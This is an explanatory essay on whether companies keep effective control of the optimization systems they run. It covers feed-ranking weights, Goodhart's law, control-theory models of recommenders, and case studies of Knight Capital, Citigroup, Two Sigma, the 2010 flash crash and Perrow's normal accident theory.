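# Do companies control the optimization systems they deploy at scale?

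## What does it mean for a company to control an optimization system?

An optimization system is software that repeatedly chooses actions to raise a measured quantity, such as profit, clicks or comments. That quantity is its objective. Large companies run such systems to trade shares, pick the advertisement a person sees and order the posts in a social media feed, and the systems make choices far faster than any staff could review them. *How does News Feed predict what you want to see?* (Lada, Wang and Yan, 2021), written by three Facebook managers, says that more than two billion people on Facebook each have over a thousand posts waiting, and that the ranking finishes in the second or so that the feed takes to load.

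Most people assume, with good reason, that the company behind an optimization system controls it. The company owns the code, can change any line of it, and can switch the system off. It employs the engineers who built the system and sees settings and logs that no outsider sees. It also loses money when the system fails, through trading losses, departing advertisers or fines, so it has a motive to use this control. The technology isn't especially mysterious either. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* opens by pointing out that researchers know a lot about how feed algorithms operate, even though people often treat them as black boxes too complicated to understand.

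Legal power over a system does not guarantee practical power over it. Knight Capital, an American trading firm, owned its trading system, could shut it off and had a reason to, yet still lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes in 2012. So it helps to separate the meanings of "control" before looking at cases.

### How the systems choose

An automated trading system reads market prices, works out which purchase or sale serves its objective, and sends orders to an exchange, often within a fraction of a second. Some of these systems bet on their own price forecasts. Others only carry out customers' orders, for instance by splitting a large order into many small ones to get a better price.

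Ad delivery is the platform's choice of who sees an ad, among the people the advertiser allows. Typically, the platform runs an auction for each open ad slot and multiplies each advertiser's bid per click by the predicted chance that the user will click. A $1 bid with a 3 percent chance of a click is worth 3 cents, so it beats a $2 bid with a 1 percent chance, which is worth 2 cents. Real auctions add other terms to this basic calculation.

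A recommendation feed does something similar with posts. It gathers candidates, predicts how the user will react to each, and sorts them by a computed score, which is what engineers mean by ranking. Facebook's system, as Lada and colleagues describe it, first uses a light model to cut the candidates to about 500, then scores those with heavier models, then adjusts the order so that one video does not follow another. The score itself usually has this form:

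score = sum of (weight × predicted probability of each user action)

X, formerly Twitter, published its algorithm in 2023. *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* (Narayanan, 2023) called it a standard engagement prediction algorithm of the kind most major platforms use. Its weights included 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a retweet and 0.5 for a like. In an invented example that ignores the other actions X counts, a holiday photo has a 30 percent chance of a like, 5 percent of a retweet and 1 percent of a reply. A political jibe has an 8 percent chance of a like, 3 percent of a retweet and 5 percent of a reply.

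Photo: (0.5 × 0.30) + (1.0 × 0.05) + (13.5 × 0.01) = 0.335

Jibe: (0.5 × 0.08) + (1.0 × 0.03) + (13.5 × 0.05) = 0.745

The jibe scores much higher than the photo, although the user is almost four times as likely to like the photo. In August 2026 X cut the reply weight to 5.0. With the other two weights unchanged, the jibe still scores higher, at 0.32 to the photo's 0.25. The photo would score higher only if the reply weight fell below 3.25.

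Li and Gao (2026) point out in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* that the probabilities in the formula are forecasts, while the weights are the platform's judgment of what each reaction is worth. The weights are therefore the first place to look for company control, and Narayanan notes that platforms change them often.

### Proxies and Goodhart's law

Companies can't directly measure whether a post was worth someone's time, at least not a billion times a day, so they use a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they want. Facebook asks people in surveys whether a post was worthwhile and uses the answers to decide how to combine its predictions, but it mostly predicts likes, comments and shares.

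Proxies tend to become less accurate when a system optimizes for them. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed this about monetary policy in the 1970s, and Goodhart's law is usually summarized as saying that a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. The number of comments on a post may track interest decently until a feed ranks posts by it. The top places then fill with posts that draw many comments for reasons other than their worth. In response, creators move towards emotionally charged formats that they know will draw reactions, and some people hire click farms or bots to fake the reactions. The best-documented case is Facebook's 2018 feed change, which rewarded comments as a sign of "meaningful" contact.

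Two studies show that engagement is a poor proxy for what users value. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study of 715 X users. The researchers surveyed each user on a standard list of 19 human values, then compared the posts in the user's feed of followed accounts with those in the feed X's algorithm had picked. Posts that clashed with the user's values were more likely to get into the algorithmic feed than posts that fitted them. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* also finds that users do not prefer the political tweets an engagement-based algorithm selects for them. Neither study shows that engagement became a worse proxy because platforms targeted it, which is the stricter claim in Goodhart's law.

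Whether a proxy is a good one also depends on whose wishes it stands for. Companies tune feeds for session length, engagement and return visits because those numbers represent attention they can sell to advertisers, according to another paper from the Knight First Amendment Institute. Engagement may be an adequate proxy for revenue.

### Four capacities

In everyday use, "control" covers four abilities: stopping a system, observing what it does, predicting what a change will do, and adjusting one behaviour without disrupting others. From here on, loss of effective control means that a company keeps the legal right to command its system but lacks at least one of these abilities when it matters.

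A company can stop an optimization system from causing harm, but often it can only do this quickly by shutting down the whole system. People hesitate to do that because a trading desk or a feed earns money every minute it runs. To stop only the harmful part, they have to know which part that is.

Observing a system means knowing what it does when it runs and to whom, and owning the code does not guarantee that knowledge. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traced the roughly 615,000 lines of code that X had released by 2025. It found that X's language model, Grok, can label each post's political leaning. A comment in the code states that the label does not affect recommendations, and nothing in the release contradicts this, but the audit concluded that it could be verified only by watching the system run with its real settings. The audit also listed 13 places where running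 code depends on something missing from the release, including the live values of 30 ranking weights. These gaps limit what outsiders can observe, but X has the missing pieces, so the gaps are poor evidence that X cannot observe its own system. Even X may have more trouble seeing how Grok judges posts, because the code receives a label such as "slop" or "spam" from the model, with no readable rule for how the label was chosen.

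Predicting what a system will do gets harder as it ages. X's release still contained code from the 2023 feed that the newer feed never calls, and this old code reads 36 settings that the release doesn't define. Bekavac and Mayer say that without a check for unreachable code, they would have reported mechanisms X no longer runs. X's engineers know more than two outside auditors do, but a newcomer to the team would risk the same mistake. Companies make up for weak prediction with A/B tests, which give a change to a random group of users and compare them with everyone else. Such a test measures only the quantities the company chose to track, and only for the weeks it chose to run the test.

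Li and Gao's simulation of X's 2023 ranking shows how a company could adjust its system and get the opposite of what it wanted. They fitted the simulation to posts about the 2024 US election and looked for weights that would shift exposure away from posts linking to low-credibility sites. Of the 2,083 sets of weights, 74.3 percent shifted exposure toward those posts. The obvious fix, counting only replies and quotes, had 6.9 percent of the effect of a rule that lowers a post's whole score unless the model predicts enough replies and quotes. Simulating X's own cut to the reply weight produced no statistically significant change in the exposure gap, though no one has shown that X made the cut for this purpose. These are simulated results, and even the better rule lowered the low-credibility share of exposure by only about 8 percent at the demanding setting they highlight.

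### What control theory adds

Control theory, the mathematics of guiding systems that change over time, defines two of the capacities more precisely. A system is observable if someone who sees only its outputs can work out its internal state. It is controllable if some sequence of inputs can move it from any state to any other. For example, a boiler with a working valve but no thermometer is controllable but not observable.

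De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, treat a platform in this spirit. They write of states, inputs and outputs rather than of observability and controllability by name, but these are the parts that both definitions need. Users, the recommender and the creators of content each have an internal state and a visible output, and each one's output feeds into the others. For a user:

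next state = f(current state, recommended item)

output = g(current state, recommended item)

The state is what the user likes or believes. The platform sees only the output, which is a click, a purchase or time spent. *The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Opinion Dynamics* (Lanzetti, Dörfler and Pagan, 2023) models the same limit, with a recommender that observes the reward it gets from a user but never the user's opinion.

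In a small example from De Pasquale and colleagues, each user's opinion is a number from 0 to 1. At every step, the feed shows content at 1 to anyone above 0.5 and content at 0 to everyone else, and the user moves a fixed fraction of the way towards it. If the fraction is a tenth, two users who start at 0.51 and 0.49 reach about 0.83 and 0.17 after ten steps. Showing random content some of the time keeps opinions away from the extremes but lowers engagement. The company in this model can therefore limit polarization, but if it measured only engagement, it would judge the polarizing feed to be the better product.

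Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, find a more serious problem. If the designer rewards engagement too heavily, the loop of users and recommender can become unstable and work against the goals it was designed for. These results come from mathematical models, and De Pasquale and colleagues call their own simulations intentionally simple. They also argue that today's recommenders rely on models far less reliable than those in the classical uses of control theory. If they are right, the ability to predict is the main concern, because nobody can work out the effect of an input without a decent model of what it acts on.

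The meanings of "controllability" and "observability" vary across the wider literature. *Can We Steer the Black-Box?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses "controllability" for a recommender's response to explicit guidance, and reports persistent resistance to guidance towards rarely seen items. *Beyond Raw Engagement* (2026), a paper on Netflix, uses "observability" for estimating what the recommender would have done without a given title or model decision, which is closer to prediction than to observation.

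### How harm adds up

When a system goes wrong, a rough relation links the damage to the company's response:

harm ≈ harm per minute × (time to detect + time to diagnose + time to stop)

The time to detect, or detection lag, runs from the start of a fault until someone who can act on it knows about it. The following two examples, a fault in a trading system and a fault in a feed, are invented.

| Fault | Harm per minute | Detect | Diagnose | Stop | Total harm |
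|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading | $1,000,000 | 2 minutes | 30 minutes | 3 minutes | $35 million |
| Ranking | $100 | 180 days | 7 days | 1 hour | about $27 million |

The totals are close, but the remedies differ greatly. Halving the time to detect the failure saves the trading firm $1 million and the feed's owner about $13 million. Halving the time to stop it saves the firm $1.5 million and the feed's owner $3,000. A fast, visible failure tests whether a company can find the cause under pressure and stop it, though a company willing to shut everything down could skip the diagnosis. A slow, hidden failure mostly tests whether the company can notice it.

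The relation assumes that harm builds at a steady rate and ends when the fault does. Both assumptions can fail for feeds. De Pasquale and colleagues give the example of a platform where a creator who gets too little exposure leaves. The small group of users who liked that creator best are then left with content they value at 0.2 instead of 0.9, and correcting the ranking afterwards does not by itself bring the creator back.

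### Inability, ignorance and unwillingness

When a harmful system keeps running, the company that owns it may know of the harm and want to end it but lack the means. It may also be unaware of the harm, or it may know and be able to end it but choose not to. In *A New Framework for Understanding Algorithmic Feeds and How to Fix Them*, the computer scientist Laura Edelson compares feeds with cars because the best choices for safety are sometimes not the most profitable.

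The three look alike from outside, and the language people use makes them harder to tell apart. Li and Gao write that a platform "cannot adopt" the weights that would help most, because they would reorder the feed too much. But X could adopt them immediately. Its product would then be very different, and perhaps much less profitable. Refusing that trade may be reasonable, but it is still unwillingness. A company is unable only if no available setting would work, or if nobody can find one that would in time.

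Ignorance can also be hard to distinguish from unwillingness, because a company can choose not to measure something it would rather not know. Dated records of who knew what, and which fixes were available to them, usually help distinguish ignorance, inability and unwillingness. If a company fixes a problem within days of a newspaper report, after a year of internal warnings, inability is a poor explanation for the delay.

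Records of that kind are scarce, which limits what any set of cases can prove. Companies seldom publish their failures, and faults that staff catch early and fix leave no public trace. The known cases come mostly from regulators, lawsuits, leaks and outside researchers, who rarely see a system's code. Bekavac and Mayer cite a review of 176 algorithm audits, of which only one had inspected source code, and that one did not concern a recommender. The known cases therefore overrepresent large and embarrassing failures, but they may also miss the slowest and best hidden ones, so nobody can work out from them how often companies lose control. The strong form of the assumption, that ownership and motive are enough for control, is easier to test, because one well-documented company that had both and still lost control would count against it.

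## Can a trading firm stop its own system in time?

Knight Capital's trading, for customers and on its own account, made up about a tenth of all dealing in US-listed shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes in detail what went wrong at the firm on August 1, 2012. It is the order by which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, settled its case against Knight. The firm neither admitted nor denied the findings, so this is the regulator's version, written with hindsight.

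### How the fault got in

The program that failed was SMARS, a router that split large "parent" orders from other parts of Knight's system into smaller "child" orders and sent those to exchanges. It contained an old routine, Power Peg, which counted the shares traded and stopped sending child orders once the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter earlier in the router's code to use it for another purpose, and did not retest Power Peg. After that change, Power Peg could not detect when an order was complete.

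If the router fills a hypothetical order for 1,000 shares in lots of 100, the counter stops it after ten child orders, but without the counter it keeps buying 100 shares at a time until someone turns it off. The flaw did no harm for seven years because nothing in Knight's system called the routine.

In July 2012 Knight wrote new code so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors' orders, due to start on August 1. Knight meant to delete Power Peg and put the new code in its place. To switch on the new code, it reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched on Power Peg. Starting on July 27, Knight installed the new code on the router's eight servers in stages, but a technician missed one. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check.

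On the morning of August 1, the same flag activated the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth. Any of several simple precautions would probably have prevented this: deleting the old code in 2003, retesting it in 2005, choosing a new flag, or having a second person check the eighth server.

Knight also received a warning before the market opened. At 8:01 that morning, an internal system began emailing a group of staff about the error, and it sent 97 messages before the 9:30 open. The messages mentioned SMARS and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on them. Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally did not review them. The SEC treats the emails as a missed chance to fix the code before the open. They were, but they would have been easier to overlook in a crowded inbox than they seem in hindsight.

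### Forty-five minutes

When the market opened, the eighth server began sending child orders continuously. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but that information never reached the router. In trying to fill 212 customer orders, Knight made about 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 19,000 trades per order. It ended up with an unintended gross position of $6.65 billion, made up of $3.5 billion in shares bought and $3.15 billion in shares sold short.

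| | Total | Average over 45 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Trades | 4 million | about 1,500 a second |
| Unwanted positions | $6.65 billion | about $2.5 million a second |
| Loss | $460 million | about $10 million a minute |

The averages are only a guide to the pace, because the router did not trade at a steady rate and the loss also depended on the prices at which Knight later closed its positions.

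Almost as soon as the market opened, Knight's senior staff saw large positions building up in the "33 Account", which temporarily held trades including those that the firm's systems could not match to a customer's order. The account had a $2 million limit. At their average rate of growth, the unwanted positions would have passed that limit in less than a second, and by the end they were more than 3,000 times as large. The limit did not stop the trading because Knight had not connected it to anything that could block an order.

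The risk display that staff were watching, PMON, had the same defect. It showed positions only after the trades had happened and could not stop new ones. It generated no automatic alerts and did not show the limits, so staff had to know each limit to see that the firm had exceeded it. When trading was heavy, as it was that morning, PMON fell behind and its figures became inaccurate. Because the 33 Account collected trades from several sources, staff could not quickly work out where the positions were coming from.

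Measured from the market open, Knight's detection lag was close to zero, and the firm spent most of the 45 minutes diagnosing the fault and stopping it. Knight had no procedure for such an incident and no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Its technology staff searched for the cause while the router kept trading.

One of their repairs, removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working, made things worse. Undoing the latest change is a natural first move when software breaks just after an update, and it works if the previous version was sound, but here the previous version included Power Peg. Incoming orders still carried the flag, so those seven servers began to do what the eighth was doing. The SEC order doesn't give the time of this step, so it's impossible to tell how much of the loss it caused.

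Knight could have stopped its router at 9:31 by cutting the connection to the exchanges, though that would have left customers' orders unfilled. But it had no rule for who should do that and when, and no staff who could see that the situation called for it. The firm already shut down certain strategies of one trading group automatically when they went past their profit-and-loss limits, but it had never applied anything similar to the router.

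A faster human response would have reduced the loss, but at the average rate, a firm that shut the system down after five minutes would still have lost around $50 million. A pre-trade control, an automatic check that blocks an order before it reaches the market, can act within the first second. Knight had one that stopped an order's price from differing from the market price by more than 9.5 percent, but it did not cover orders that arrived before the open for the opening auction, and all 212 orders were of that kind. The SEC suggested a simpler check that requires no understanding of Power Peg, which is to compare the orders leaving the router with the orders entering it.

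Knight's mistake also affected other investors. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10 percent while Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume, so others bought and sold at distorted prices. The SEC (2013) announced a settlement with a $12 million penalty, far less than the error had already cost.

### A smaller loss ten months earlier

Knight had also had a more general warning. Over a weekend in October 2011, it ran a disaster recovery test with made-up data. When the market opened on Monday, one of its trading desks mistakenly kept using the test data and quoted prices based on it. The error cost Knight nearly $7.5 million, about a sixtieth of the later loss.

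Knight responded by limiting the quoting system to market hours, setting it to stop quoting after a trade, and adding a line about test data to a checklist. These fixes were sensible, but none changed the router. The SEC concluded that Knight had prevented that exact problem from recurring but had not asked whether its other systems could also send wrong orders.

In both incidents, Knight had no effective control between a malfunctioning system and the market. In the firm's defence, the incidents involved different desks and different code, and a firm can't re-examine everything it owns after each small loss. But Knight's compliance staff had another chance to notice the gap in 2011, when a new federal rule on market access required the firm to assess its controls. They mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each one worked, which could not reveal a missing control.

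### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

Ten years after Knight's failure, a trader at Citigroup's London broker made a typing error that was potentially far larger, but the bank lost about a tenth as much as Knight had. Two British regulators fined the firm in connection with the error. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which polices market conduct, described the events almost minute by minute in its *Final Notice* (2024). The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the arm of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks and large investment firms, went further back into the firm's history in its own *Final Notice* (2024).

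On May 2, 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares as a hedge. The order screen had one box for the value in dollars and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the units box. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the entry created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion.

The trader checked the field on the screen that showed the value of the basket. That morning the field's price feed was down, and the software had substituted a price of −1. It multiplied 58 million units by −1 and displayed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected. Other fields on the screen showed the true value, but the trader didn't look at them.

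What happened next depended on whether a check could block an order or only warn about it. The amounts below are the FCA's, rounded.

| Check | Stopped | Left to trade |
|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks, which no trader can override | $248 billion | $196 billion |
| Soft blocks, which a trader can override | nothing | $196 billion |
| Final confirmation box | nothing | $196 billion |
| Orders that the trading system did not accept | $7 billion | $189 billion |
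| Automatic suspensions during trading | $163 billion | about $25 billion |

The warnings failed mainly because of how the software presented them, not because of the trader's character. It put all 711 in one pop-up, with only the first 18 lines visible, and a single button overrode every soft block at once. One soft block, a $100 million limit on the whole basket, was the right check for this situation. But because of the missing price data, its message read only that the basket's value could not be found, and the trader would have had to scroll to the bottom of the list to see it. The confirmation box that followed did show the total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked OK.

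Familiarity probably contributed, since people who dismiss a warning most days for trivial reasons tend to dismiss it when it matters. In November 2020, after a much smaller mishap on the same desk, a trader had explained that this pop-up appeared frequently because of problems with market data and price limits.

The remaining orders went to an algorithm that spreads its trades over the day in proportion to normal trading volume. Luckily, this slowed the selling. In just under 14 minutes the algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares, 24 times what the trader had intended but only about 0.3 percent of the basket. A main index of European shares fell to just over 4 percent below its previous close within five minutes of the first sales. Citigroup lost $48 million, or about $3.5 million a minute.

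Nobody whose job was to watch for such errors caught this one. The desk that normally monitored the bank's own orders was on scheduled leave and had handed over to a second desk, which usually looked after clients' orders. The second desk received 284 alerts, each about an order above $25 million, and passed none on. Its staff could see that the market was falling and were calling around the firm and reading newswires to find out why. A third team's monitoring system filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. That team emailed about the problem at 9:31, some 20 minutes after it was over, and followed up four hours later when nobody had replied.

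The trader noticed the problem at 9:07, while checking that a junior colleague had booked something correctly. A separate risk screen showed a large and fast-growing bet against European shares, so the trader went back to the order and, after several attempts, cancelled it at 9:10:30. Detection took about ten minutes, and diagnosing and stopping the error together took less than four, whereas at Knight detection was the shorter part.

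### What Citigroup already knew

A hard block on the total value of a basket would have cancelled the entire order. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had had one since May 2013, but London went without one for nine more years, until 11 days after the incident. The firm also took three days to cut its hard limit on a single order from $2 billion to $250 million. Within the same week it restored a safeguard that suspends trading in a stock after a large price move. The firm had loosened that trigger from 5 percent to 15 percent in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and had not reviewed it since. The company was able to make these fixes within days, but nobody had made them a priority for most of those nine years.

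The PRA also found that the bank's internal auditors had identified part of the weakness. In August 2020 they reported that nobody in its European business was checking whether traders had good reason to override soft blocks in its order systems, including this one. They wrote that erroneous orders might go through and disrupt the market. By the end of the period the PRA examined, however, the firm had resolved a significant majority of the issues its auditors and compliance staff had raised.

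A May 2021 incident at Citigroup looks even more like Knight's. The firm's router began sending an exchange about 600 orders a second in a single stock, and it had generated 1,066,493 by the time staff shut it off. The exchange noticed first, at 2:27 p.m., and Citigroup cancelled the order 18 minutes later. At 600 a second, that many orders take about half an hour, so the router had probably been sending them for some 12 minutes before anyone noticed. Four months earlier, engineers had turned off one check in the router because another system already performed it. Because of a bug, this also turned off the check for duplicate orders, which should have raised the alarm.

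Limits also fail when the people they restrict can change them. Between January 2020 and February 2021, Citigroup's equity derivatives traders made about 985 changes to the maximum trade size in a system that quotes prices to clients. Company policy required a committee to approve each change, but the traders did not know this and never obtained approval. Only 31 of the changes raised the limit, so the danger may have been small. The hedge fund Two Sigma had a similar weakness involving the investment models themselves.

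### Two Sigma and the unlocked database

Two Sigma uses computer models to forecast the prices of shares and other assets, and trades on the forecasts. The firm kept some models' parameters, the numbers that determine how a model turns data into a forecast, in a database. According to ThinkAdvisor's *Ex-Two Sigma Quant Charged With Fraud by Federal Prosecutors* (2025), the SEC found in January 2025 that the firm took four years to address staff warnings that numerous employees had unfettered access to this database. Two Sigma paid $90 million in penalties and voluntarily repaid $165 million to the funds and accounts that had lost money.

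The SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) alleges that in the meantime Jian Wu, a researcher at the firm, used the access to secretly alter at least 14 models between November 2021 and August 2023. He had presented the models as sources of original forecasts, but the changes allegedly made them in effect copy the forecasts of other Two Sigma models. This can do harm even when the copied forecasts are good. If a fund gives three models equal weight and the third secretly copies the first, the first model's forecast counts for two thirds of the decision, and the fund makes bigger and more concentrated bets than its managers chose.

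The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges in *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud* that Wu changed the models' parameters after the firm had reviewed and approved them for release. It also alleges that he tested models on data that gave a false picture of how they would perform. He was paid about $23 million for 2022, up from $2.8 million the year before. If the charges are true, this is a case of Goodhart's law in which a person did the optimizing, because the firm rewarded a measure of how good a model looked and Wu raised that measure.

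None of this has been tested at trial, and prosecutors described Wu as a fugitive in September 2025. He gave a different account in a December 2023 court filing, blaming the losses on the firm's "abysmally weak controls" and its investment decisions, and writing that researchers commonly changed their models without approval. If he is right, he is much less to blame, but the firm had even less control over its models. On either account, a researcher could alter a live model without approval, and the firm did not notice for well over a year.

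The founders' quarrel may explain why the firm waited so long, but nobody has shown that it delayed this particular fix, and founders don't usually decide who can access a database. Parmar (2023) reported that the two men, then the only members of the management committee, disagreed so badly that the firm listed their dispute as a material risk to clients. According to ThinkAdvisor, the same filing acknowledged that the dispute was affecting employees' ability to carry out important engineering work. Wu himself blamed the dispute for the weak controls. The dispute has continued since the repair. Bloomberg's *Two Sigma Co-CEO Scott Hoffman Quits as Infighting Drags On* (2026) covers the resignation of a co-chief executive who cited "ongoing governance challenges".

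The losses built up far more slowly than Knight's. Spread over roughly 21 months, $165 million comes to about $180 a minute, day and night, less than a fifty-thousandth of Knight's rate. The total was still more than a third of Knight's loss, though it counts only the clients who lost money and so may overstate the net effect. An emergency stop would not have helped, because nobody knew there was a problem.

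Two Sigma's case also falls somewhere between ignorance and unwillingness. It knew for years that employees could change live models, but apparently did not know that one of them was doing so to this extent. It remained unaware of the harm because it failed to act on the weakness.

### Scoring the three firms

The scores below are judgments, and those for Two Sigma rest partly on allegations.

| Capacity | Knight, 2012 | Citigroup, 2022 | Two Sigma, 2021–2023 |
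|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping the system | Too late, after 45 minutes | Mostly present: automatic blocks, then a manual cancellation | No sign of difficulty once the firm knew |
| Observing what it does | Partial: staff saw the positions but not their source | Absent for about ten minutes | Absent for about 21 months |
| Predicting the effect of a change | Absent: a repair spread the fault | Weak: the firm tested systems one at a time, never an order's path through all of them | Absent: the approved models were not the ones running |
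| Steering one behaviour | Absent: staff could not isolate the faulty routine | Present: the system suspended individual stocks, and the trader cancelled a single basket | Weak: the firm's trades departed from its intended strategies |

All three firms lost effective control for a time. Citigroup lost it for minutes and lost an amount of money that a large bank can absorb, so its case is also evidence that layered automatic checks work, even when several layers are badly designed and the people watching them miss the problem.

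Knight is the clearest counterexample to the idea that ownership and motive are enough for control, but it provides little evidence about whether complicated software is beyond a company's understanding. Its router followed fixed rules. An engineer who read the code could have worked out exactly what Power Peg would do, and the correct result was clear, since the shares traded should equal the shares ordered. The same is true of Citigroup's basket, where the algorithm carried out a mistaken instruction just as its designers intended. Neither failure came from software raising its objective in an unwelcome way.

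Two Sigma's models are closer to the systems that rank posts or choose ads, because they make forecasts and the firm acts on them. No simple calculation shows whether a forecasting model is working properly. A bad month may be a fault or bad luck, and a good month can hide a fault, so problems are much harder to observe than they were at Knight. But detecting the failure at Two Sigma did not require anyone to interpret the forecasts or understand the parameters. A program that compared the live parameters with the approved ones every night would have found the changes by the next morning. Such a program would not help if a model did something its owner did not want without anyone having tampered with it.

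## Can a firm control its algorithm when it reacts to other firms' algorithms?

A trading algorithm can work exactly as its owner designed it, with no bug and no tampering, and still help to cause something the owner never wanted. Its results depend on prices, and prices depend on what every other firm does. Many of those firms also use algorithms, which watch the same prices and orders and respond within a fraction of a second:

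price = f(own orders, other firms' orders)

other firms' next orders = g(price, own orders)

A firm controls only its own orders. Min and Borch (2022), in *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading*, found that firms normally test a strategy on past market data and then gradually increase the money behind it. These are sensible precautions, but the other firms' orders in past data can't change in response to the test, and a small live trial shows only how the market reacts to small trades on the days of the trial.

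### The flash crash of May 6, 2010

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, US markets lost about $1 trillion in value in less than half an hour, then regained most of it. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, investigated with the SEC. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, whose main findings came out that September, traces the fall to one large but legitimate sale on a bad day. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, wrote in *Crash Cart* (2010) that economic news from Europe had already made traders nervous, and that by mid-afternoon sellers were struggling to find buyers.

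The sale consisted of 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth $4.1 billion. An E-Mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The seller, a mutual fund company, used an algorithm set to sell at 9 percent of the volume traded over the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

This rule used trading volume as a proxy for how much the market could absorb. Suppose 20,000 contracts change hands in one minute, so the algorithm sells 1,800 in the next. If fast traders then pass the same contracts back and forth until volume reaches 100,000 a minute, the algorithm sells 9,000, even though no new buyers have arrived.

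Something close to this happened. High-frequency traders, firms whose algorithms buy and sell within seconds and avoid holding much for long, bought many of the first contracts and soon began reselling them, mostly to one another.

| Time (p.m., New York) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The algorithm starts selling |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders sell too, and the E-Mini falls about 3 percent |
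| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | They trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings; the price falls another 1.7 percent |
| 2:45:28 | The Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) automatically pauses E-Mini trading for five seconds |
| About 2:51 | The algorithm finishes, with prices already rising |
| About 3:00 | Most shares are back near their earlier prices |

By the time of the pause, buyers' standing orders in E-Mini futures had shrunk to less than 1 percent of their level that morning. The fall had also spread to shares, because some firms profit by trading on price gaps between the futures and the shares until the gaps close. Many firms' systems stopped trading when prices moved so sharply. With so few buyers left, some shares sold for a penny. Exchanges later cancelled about 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 percent above or below those of a few minutes earlier.

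The five-second pause gave buyers time to return. Slowing trading in individual stocks on the New York Stock Exchange had not helped, probably because the same shares kept trading elsewhere. Unlike a trading firm, an exchange can pause everyone who trades a contract there.

The fund company could have cancelled its order at any moment, and the algorithm followed its instructions throughout, but the company didn't have a good prediction of how the market would respond. In a similar earlier sale, staff and algorithms had taken price and time into account, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours to sell. This time, selling the same number took about 20 minutes. Choosing such a crude rule on a nervous day was a mistake, but it's hard to believe anyone at the company expected it to contribute to a trillion-dollar fall.

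### Who or what caused it?

The official report did not name the seller, but CNN Money's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) noted that other outlets had widely identified it as Waddell & Reed, a Kansas asset manager. The company said in May that it was one of possibly 250 investors trading the contract that day and had not meant to disrupt the market. CME, which runs the exchange, said the order was only about 1 percent of the day's volume. That is a weak defence, since the order was all on one side and traded within 20 minutes, but it does show that the sale would not have moved prices so far without other traders' reactions.

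In 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' home in London, with pushing the price down by placing large sell orders that he intended to cancel. He pleaded guilty the next year. His orders probably added to the selling pressure on May 6, 2010, but he had used the same tactic on many other days without a crash.

A third dispute is about late data. The New York Stock Exchange's own data feed was about 0.008 seconds late on average, but for several stocks the data the exchange sent to the public feed arrived more than 20 seconds late. Trading firms compare the two feeds to check their data, and when the feeds differed, many systems automatically stopped trading. The official investigators concluded that these pauses did not play a dominant role, but Eric Aldrich and colleagues argued in 2017 that the data problem was a critical part of the crash.

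These explanations are compatible, and the disagreement is mostly about how much weight each deserves. The event lasted less than half an hour, but regulators took almost five months to publish their explanation, even with access to trading records that no firm had. A firm trading that afternoon therefore had no realistic chance of diagnosing the event in time.

### August 2007, at human speed

This kind of failure can also happen slowly. Kirilenko and Lo (2013), in *Moore's Law versus Murphy's Law*, also discuss the losses that many quantitative hedge funds suffered over several days in August 2007. These funds used similar models, so they had bought many of the same shares and bet against many of the same others. The most widely accepted explanation is that one large fund sold its holdings quickly, perhaps to raise cash after losses elsewhere. This moved prices against the other funds,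 which cut their own positions to limit their losses and so moved prices further. Prices rebounded sharply on August 10, which suggests that the selling had caused most of the losses, rather than bad news about the companies.

Each fund knew its own positions but could not see how many others held the same ones. Its risk estimates in effect assumed that it could sell those positions without many others selling at the same time. The managers had days to intervene, and many did so by selling.

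### Are such accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow gave the best-known argument that some accidents are unavoidable. He developed his normal accident theory from the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and set it out in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that a system is prone to unavoidable accidents if it has both complex interactions and tight coupling. Complex interactions are unplanned sequences of events that operators cannot see or cannot quickly understand. Tight coupling means that one part's output feeds the next so quickly, and with so little slack, that people have no time to step in.

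Nuclear plants and automated markets are both tightly coupled and prone to unexpected interactions. Dams are also tightly coupled, but engineers can follow how their parts affect one another. Universities have many unexpected interactions, which usually unfold slowly enough for someone to intervene. Perrow called accidents in systems with both features "normal" because they follow from the system's structure, however rarely they happen. He also warned that safety devices can increase the danger by making people overconfident and by adding parts that can interact in unexpected ways.

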